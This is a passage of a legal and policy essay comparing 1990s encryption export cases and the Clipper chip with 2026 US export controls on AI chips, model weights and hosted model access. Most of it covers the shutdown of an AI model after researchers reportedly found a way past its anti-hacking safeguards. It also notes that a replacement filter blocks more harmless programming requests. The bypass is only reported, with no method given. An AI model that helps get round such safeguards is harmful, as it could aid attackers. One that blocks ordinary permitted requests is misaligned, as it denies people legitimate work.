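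Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as an objection to the President's foreign policy, which he refused to examine. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort. But only the first person had to do that work, because everyone else could copy that person's file.

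In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district court after President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Karn (1999) told a cryptography mailing list in *Good news in my crypto case* that a new judge had granted him a hearing and the right to demand evidence from the government. The January 2000 rules then allowed him to export his code, and he let the court dismiss the case as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

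### Bernstein's four rulings

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. He wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn such a function into a cipher. It filled less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added the hash function. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. By October 1993 the department had classified both the program and his academic paper about it as munitions. It stopped classifying the paper as a munition only after he sued in 1995.

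Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she refused to dismiss his suit and found that source code is speech. The government argued that code was different because it made a machine do something. Patel answered that a player piano roll also directs a machine, yet the First Amendment still protects the music. That December, in a second decision under the same name, she held that the munitions licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a ban on publishing without permission. Bernstein then challenged the Commerce Department's replacement rules, and in August 1997 Patel struck those down too, because they singled out encryption software.

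The fourth ruling was the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), in which the panel sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely enough for others to check. She reasoned that a licensing scheme for such writing needs strict limits, and she found almost none in this one. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the President. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

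Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she took no position on object code. The government had not tried to show that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, which might have justified even a prior restraint. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He thought Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

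### Why the Bernstein opinion is not a precedent

EFF, which represented Bernstein, calls the case a "landmark legal victory" that greatly reduced the barriers to publishing encryption software. It says the government loosened its rules while appealing but does not mention that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion.

Exporters still needed licences after the May 1999 decision because the courts had put Patel's order on hold during the appeal. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) advised clients to keep applying and called it certain that the issue would eventually reach the Supreme Court, but it never did. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after Gore promised new rules, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which was then no longer binding. The new rules arrived in January 2000, and in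 April, as Post records, the court dismissed the appeal without rehearing the case and returned it to Patel's court.

The lawsuit may still have influenced the government, which faced a real risk of losing in the Supreme Court. But officials were also under pressure from Congress and the software industry, and the sequence of events cannot show how much each mattered. Bernstein went back to court over the rules that remained. In October 2002 the government said that it would not enforce several of them and that his case was therefore moot, according to a Bernstein press release forwarded to a mailing list in McCullagh's *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (2002). The court dismissed the suit the following year. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger complained that the government ended such cases by saying it did not intend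 to enforce the law as written.

Junger had lost in the district court, but his case set the more durable precedent. He taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the rules might bar him from admitting foreign students to the class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

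In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would actually reduce them, though national security can outweigh free speech. The court sent the case back without doing this weighing, so that the lower court could first consider the government's new rules.

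### DVD codes and skeleton keys

The next major case did reach the weighing stage, and the publisher lost. Film studios encrypted DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped write DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing such tools, and won an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies of it.

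In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with the Sixth that the First Amendment covers code, but it upheld the order. The judges reasoned that a blueprint or recipe does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas a program can take effect at the click of a mouse and spread around the world at once. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. Congress may ban keys that open jail cells, even if a few have slogans engraved on them, because the ban targets what the keys do. The order therefore had to pass only the easier test for content-neutral rules. Corley had not suggested any narrower way to stop the program from spreading.

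DeCSS was already widely available online, and the order did not remove it. Corley's case differed from Bernstein's because no official had the power to grant or refuse permission to publish. Congress had defined the forbidden tools, and a judge had decided whether DeCSS was one.

### Papers and training code

A research paper about an AI model has the best claim to protection. Even the State Department dropped its attempt to license Bernstein's paper. The best counterargument is that some writing is dangerous in itself. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, and the government dropped the case only after others published similar material. A detailed recipe for a dangerous virus might justify a similar order, but very few papers about training models would.

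Training code is source code that researchers write and other researchers read, so *Junger* covers it. A government lawyer would reply, as Judge Nelson did, that people mainly want code to run it. But running the training code for a frontier model also takes data and thousands of chips. The code does little without them, just as Snuffle did little without a hash function, so it would be hard to prove that publishing it causes harm.

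### Published weights

Model weights are the hardest case because, unlike training code, they are ready to use. The argument against protecting them starts from Fletcher's reason for protecting source code, which was that people write it for other people to read. Nobody writes weights, and reading them teaches no argument or method. In that respect they are closer to object code, on which she took no position. Patel had also supported her ruling by noting that copyright protects software as a literary work. That comparison helps less here because American copyright requires a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

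The case for protecting published weights as speech is that a laboratory releasing them is communicating with other researchers, who can use them to check its claims, search for hidden behaviour and study how the network represents ideas. Post favoured the same approach to encryption. He drew the legal line between code that forms part of a public discussion and code that people merely use, whatever its form. He also pointed out that although a film projector expresses nothing, a law requiring a licence for every projector would raise a First Amendment question because of its effect on films. A similar argument applies to AI models, since many people now use them to write and look things up.

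Post's distinction is difficult to apply to model weights because the same file serves both purposes. A safety researcher and a fraudster download the same file, and the publisher cannot tell them apart. A court might protect a release to a research group and still uphold a limit on releasing that file to everyone.

Civil-liberties groups, including EFF, treat the encryption cases as precedents, and they opposed restrictions on open weights when the Commerce Department asked for public comments in 2024. The department decided to monitor open models rather than restrict them, and its export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, so its lawyers did not have to defend a ban in court. If they ever have to, they can argue again, as they did against Bernstein, that officials control software "solely on the basis of what it does". Their opponents can quote a 1978 memorandum in which the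 Justice Department's own lawyers warned that parts of the munitions rules were aimed at communication and needed a stricter test.

A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* would probably find that the First Amendment covers the publication of model weights, but uphold a carefully written restriction. The restriction would need to define the dangerous capability, set a deadline for decisions and provide a right to go to court. A rule that let officials refuse permission on general national security grounds would have the defects that Fletcher found in 1999.

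Under the Sixth Circuit's standard, the government would also need evidence that its restriction works, which makes foreign availability a constitutional question. If anyone can download equally capable weights from a Chinese company, a ban on American publication may not reduce the harm. But judges may not examine the evidence closely. Richey refused to, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court deferred heavily to the government's security judgments when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

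These arguments help only developers who want to publish. A company that keeps its weights secret is not communicating anything through them, so it would have a much weaker free speech claim against a rule requiring it to guard them from theft or to get a licence before sending a private copy abroad.

### Answers from a hosted model

A company that sells hosted access can make a different claim, that the model's answers are speech. In a 2023 article, the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that these answers usually deserve protection, partly because the developer's choices shape them and partly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in their own writing. Peter Salib argued in 2024 that the answers are not protected speech, because nobody decides to say the particular words that come out. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a social media case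 decided that year, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company that leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool is still expressing itself through those decisions.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case that a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Like Patel's first ruling, this one was on a motion to dismiss, so the company could raise the argument again with evidence. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, urged an immediate appeal, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any higher court had considered the question.

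Other courts have mostly decided cases without answering whether AI output is speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT. She applied the demanding standard that protects publishers when they write about public figures, and did not address whether the output was speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, but the man who sued had used AI to make his own parody videos. Judge Lin's 2026 ruling for Anthropic protected the company's public criticism of the Pentagon, which is speech by people.

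An older case from the Second Circuit may fit AI agents better. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and it told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the signals in that form because they were meant to bypass the customer's own judgment. There is a fair argument that a model provides speech when it explains a trade to an investor. The argument is much weaker when the model sends the order straight to the exchange's computer, because nobody reads the message before it takes effect.

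## Export controls applied to AI models

The Commerce Department kept its export licensing powers after it relaxed the encryption rules in 2000, and Congress renewed those powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In 2022 the department began applying them to the chips that developers use to train AI models. It extended them to model weights in January 2025 and to hosted access in June 2026, although it had told cloud companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. Customs officers can stop a chip at a port, but weights are a file, and a user of a hosted model never receives the model.

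### Chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It defined "advanced" by how many calculations a chip could do each second and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Training a frontier model needs both, because thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. The rule came "with remarkably little media attention" (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026), since few people outside the field were thinking about AI before ChatGPT.

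Nvidia responded much as software companies had responded to the 40-bit limit, by making products that fell just inside the rule.

| Date | What the US government did | What it meant for Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips above set limits on both calculating speed and data links | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but had slower links |
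| October 2023 | Dropped the test for links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule | Nvidia sold the H20, which had far less calculating speed |
| April 2025 | Told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence | Sales stopped until that summer, when officials agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would license the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent of the revenue | Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 to approved customers |

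Officials had much more leverage over chips than over encryption. A few companies design the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. These companies rely on American technology, and the United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign products that depend on it. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. Chips can't be downloaded the way encryption software can, and China's closest substitutes, from Huawei, are slower and scarcer.

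The controls have made computing power harder to get in China without cutting it off. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first rule. Smugglers also brought chips into China, about 140,000 in 2024 according to the middle estimate of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some legislators therefore want chips that can report their location. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers they might not otherwise have won.

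### Weights and the computing threshold

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It limited chip exports to most countries and, for the first time, required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. The weights control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A leading chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed, and perhaps a third of that in real training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have needed about five weeks to reach the threshold, and DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed more than four years. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on V3, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, yet the model came close to the best American ones on many tests. A key-length limit measures how hard a message is to break, which is what officials care about,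 while a computing threshold measures only how much computation went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each calculation.

The rule's drafters accounted for foreign availability by exempting published weights and the weights of any private model less powerful than the best published one. As open models improved, the control would have applied only to the few private models still ahead of them.

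Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Officials never enforced the weights control, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It would have given the government some leverage over developers that wanted to keep their weights in foreign data centres, since such companies are easy to find and have reputations to protect. It would have done little to prevent theft, because it relied on exporters applying for licences.

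Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no later order can recall them, as with PGP in 1991. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

American companies use these models too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters. The companies like the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at their work. The chairs want to restrict buying, by keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,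 and to build up American open models. Requiring a licence to publish American weights would work against the second aim, and Chinese models would remain available.

### From release to shutdown in four days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. The company first gave the model to 12 American companies that run important systems, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 40 more software companies, and the government then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas.

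*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in Fortune magazine, describes how that cooperation soured. Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, and officials suspected that one, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but it lost trust over the episode. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the next release.

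That release came on Tuesday 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable for hacking. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

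On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees in its own American offices, or face civil and criminal penalties. American citizens and permanent residents could still use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed online.

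Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended without a deal on Tuesday 16 June, the day Bloomberg published the letter. On 26 June, in a second letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. Fable stayed unavailable to users until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

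### Two accounts of the ultimatum

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and is its former AI czar, said it had imposed the controls reluctantly, as a last resort. He wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks denied that the controls were linked to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls. It also reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

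Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix anything. People close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained a demand and a deadline but no details of the problem. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company also maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

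The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software weaknesses that Fable found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Anthropic added that researchers at Commerce's testing centre had examined its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

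It is harder to fault officials for wanting a pause. They had only hours to judge a technical report, and Anthropic had described the model underneath Fable as too dangerous for general release. The company also acknowledges that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. But if officials needed a pause to study the report, they could have asked for one on better terms than a 90-minute deadline.

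### Whether a prompt is an export

When someone in Paris sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, the question and the answer cross the border but the model does not. Lutnick's letter treated giving that person access as an export of the model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Commerce had never before treated a whole AI model as a controlled item or access to one as an export.

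The order was an "is informed" letter, which export rules let Commerce send privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies. Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a regulation about customers who might pass items to military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to Canadians and Germans too. The other was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It covers technology that several agencies have identified together, through a process that includes public comment and considers what foreign countries are developing. A court would probably have asked whether Commerce had gone through that process for AI models.

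Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". The deemed export rule, familiar from encryption, applies only when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Commerce explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item may not count, and the mere possibility of access does not. A Fable user sees answers but never the weights, the design or the source code. The rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct an approximation of the source code. If giving someone a working program does not release its technology, letting them send questions to a program is even less likely to do so.

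Past practice supports the same conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export unless they also received technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items, and its supporters presumably thought the department lacked that power. The bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, though, because it has not been enacted and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

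The government has two reasonable replies. First, its lawyers could argue that access to a model amounts to release because developers can distill it, meaning they train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. Second, Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A detailed answer about how to build a cyberweapon might fit that definition, and the company plainly releases the answer to the user.

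Rozenshtein's theory is the stronger of the two, but it supports a much narrower order than the one issued. It would justify a control on particular dangerous answers, or on access to a model whose filters did not work, but the letter mentioned neither specific answers nor the controlled items they might help someone build. The distillation argument has the weakness that the Harvard essay identifies, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release. The order was easiest to justify for foreign employees who could handle the weights themselves, but they were among the people Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

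Commerce might have turned to the Treasury Department's sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the sanctions statute contains an exception for "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Lawyers who studied the letter agreed that its legal basis was untested but disagreed about how weak it was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the framework at least plausible, unlike the Pentagon's supply chain label.

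Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion's main argument was that Commerce had gone beyond what the 2018 Act allows. Legion had few other arguments available, because the Act exempts most export decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

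Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on it. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases of Karn and Bernstein also ended after the government changed its rules. If the government can impose a control in an afternoon and lift it within weeks, it may never have to defend that control in court.

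### A voluntary order and its effects

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The government could have such a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump dropped that after industry leaders objected, according to R Street Institute.

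Section 3 of the order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". R Street considers the Fable directive exactly the preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. The directive and the disclaimer are legally compatible, because the disclaimer covers only the powers in that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would notice that refusing a request under the order could be followed by a letter under the 2018 Act.

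OpenAI delayed the general release of its next model, although no law required it to. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it in place of the open launch he had planned. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

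People on the right and left concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. One person familiar with the June events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order was really an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion and added that, without public rules, an administration could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner and not the other. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described the July arrangements as a transfer of power from developers to the government.

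The description fits the summer of 2026 well. A developer had to show its model to officials, wait for an answer and accept their choice of first customers. But an ordinary licensing system also has written standards, a deadline and a way to appeal, and this one has none that outsiders can see. An official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. That threshold is set by one company's product and will mean less each month as other models pass it. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese technology column in クラウド Watch, reports that the review also does not cover open-weight models, which nobody can switch off after release.

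Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. At the start of December 2026, the public therefore still could not read the rules of the review process for developers.

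### What switching off Fable achieved

Controls on access to a hosted model take effect quickly because the developer keeps the model. Officials in the 1990s could not remove PGP from computers in Amsterdam, but in 2026 one letter was enough to cut off every Fable user in the world in under five hours, because the only working copies were on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The government also had unusual leverage over Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and could not easily do so while defying a federal order.

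Anthropic made concessions to end the standoff. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. Under Anthropic's proposal, a bypass would score low if weaker, widely available models could do the same thing. This applies the same reasoning as foreign availability in export controls.

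The directive seems to have achieved little in its narrower aim of keeping a dangerous ability from foreigners. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 to get the results in Amazon's report. The directive mostly burdened people whom officials had no quarrel with. Americans lost the model along with everyone else, much as they had ended up with browsers with weak encryption in the 1990s. Security teams lost a tool for repairing their own systems, and the new filter blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

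None of this would hold for a model far ahead of its competitors. The delay might then be worth having, and its length would depend on how quickly rivals caught up. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind, withholding an American model's most dangerous ability would keep it from others for roughly that long. Defenders can use the time to repair software, as the Glasswing partners were supposed to do. A longer ban gains little, and distillation may shorten the lead whenever customers can use the model.

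### Arguments from the encryption controls

William Reinsch was under secretary of commerce for export administration when his bureau took over encryption licensing in 1996. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he warns that strict controls cut off revenue that companies need for their next products and push buyers towards foreign alternatives, which then improve. His examples include encryption, night vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors.

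Others go further and consider such controls futile. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that American export rules mean nothing to criminals and that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

Reinsch does not think the history of encryption controls settles the matter. He argues that loose controls fail too, because large-scale exports will reach China and Russia one way or another, and that this matters more now that the United States has a close rival. He doubts that any technical fix will last and finds "no clear better choice", so he prefers that the country try to innovate faster than its competitors. Jenkins is right that a published model cannot be recalled, but the encryption controls failed for reasons that apply to some parts of AI more than others. Chips cannot be emailed, and a company can withdraw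 a model it hosts. The controls of the 1990s also delayed strong encryption in popular products for years, so a control that eventually fails can still slow the spread of a technology.

Critics who want better-designed controls object mainly to how officials used this power. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish a technical definition of the models it worries about and put them in an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer faces the same rule. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

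Anthropic also wants a statute. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. The endorsement deserves some suspicion, because companies often welcome rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for that reason.

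The best argument against a statute is that it would make permanent, for every later administration, a power that officials have so far used on one company. R Street objects more broadly, expecting any approval stage to slow American developers relative to Chinese ones. Congress could answer both objections by limiting the power or removing it, perhaps by writing into law the old advice that remote access is not an export. If Congress does nothing, Commerce keeps a power whose limits no court has defined. In 1999, Judge Fletcher objected to encryption licensing because officials had no firm deadline and applicants could not go to court. In the AI case, Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice, and the only lawsuit ended before a judge could rule.

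## The Clipper chip and tracking of AI chips

An export licence lets officials decide who may receive a product but gives them little control over it afterwards. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to build that control into the product itself with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the government would keep. The administration hoped to give Americans strong encryption while preserving the police's ability to wiretap. Some members of Congress now want AI chips to have a built-in way to check that those sold abroad have not ended up in China.

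### AT&T's telephone and the government's chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone who owned the same device. It used the 56-bit DES, which police could not break during an investigation. Blaze, then a young cryptographer at AT&T, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would buy the device, so the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute for DES. The government persuaded AT&T to use the substitute, partly by promising to buy a large number of the new units, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

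On 16 April 1993 the administration announced the substitute, the Clipper chip. In *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the White House told the Attorney General to buy several thousand devices with money from forfeited criminal assets and to ask manufacturers to install the chip. Its use was voluntary. Manufacturers' main reason to adopt it was that the government would let them export it, although its encryption was far stronger than that of the 40-bit products they could otherwise easily sell abroad.

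The plan relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that authorities can decrypt calls. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. If the agency had published Skipjack, anyone could have written it into software and left out the escrow. The government therefore made it available only inside sealed chips, which the company Mykotronx programmed.

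Skipjack used an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than a DES key. The government let a small panel of outside experts examine the cipher. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written for the Open Technology Institute, reports the panel's estimate that it would take 36 years for Skipjack to become as cheap to break as DES was then, which works out to 18 months for each extra bit.

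### How police would have decrypted a call

The Clipper chip used three kinds of key. The two devices agreed on a new session key for each call and used it to scramble the conversation. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, and the government held a copy. All the chips shared a single family key.

At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted under the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data and used to detect changes. The sending chip encrypted the whole block under the family key. A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field with a valid checksum.

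No single agency held a whole unit key. The government split each key into two shares, which police could combine using exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, shares beginning 0110 and 1101 would produce a key beginning 1011. Either share alone gave no information about the key. In February 1994, the administration chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury to hold the shares, according to the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994).

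To listen to a suspect, police would have followed these steps:

1. Get a court order, tap the line, and record the encrypted call along with its access field.
2. Open the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. Present the serial number and proof of legal authority to the two agencies.
4. Combine the agencies' shares into the unit key.
5. Use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

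The chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who had it could decrypt any recorded call the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt. Only the rules for handling keys would have limited police to the calls a judge had approved.

Supporters made a reasonable case. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes a system meant to combine strong security with authorised access to particular communications. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had led the panel that examined Skipjack, and Smid was a manager at NIST. Most telephone calls in 1993 were unencrypted, so a business that bought a Clipper telephone would have gained protection from competitors and foreign spies while remaining as exposed to a court order as before.

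### Two favourable comments out of 320

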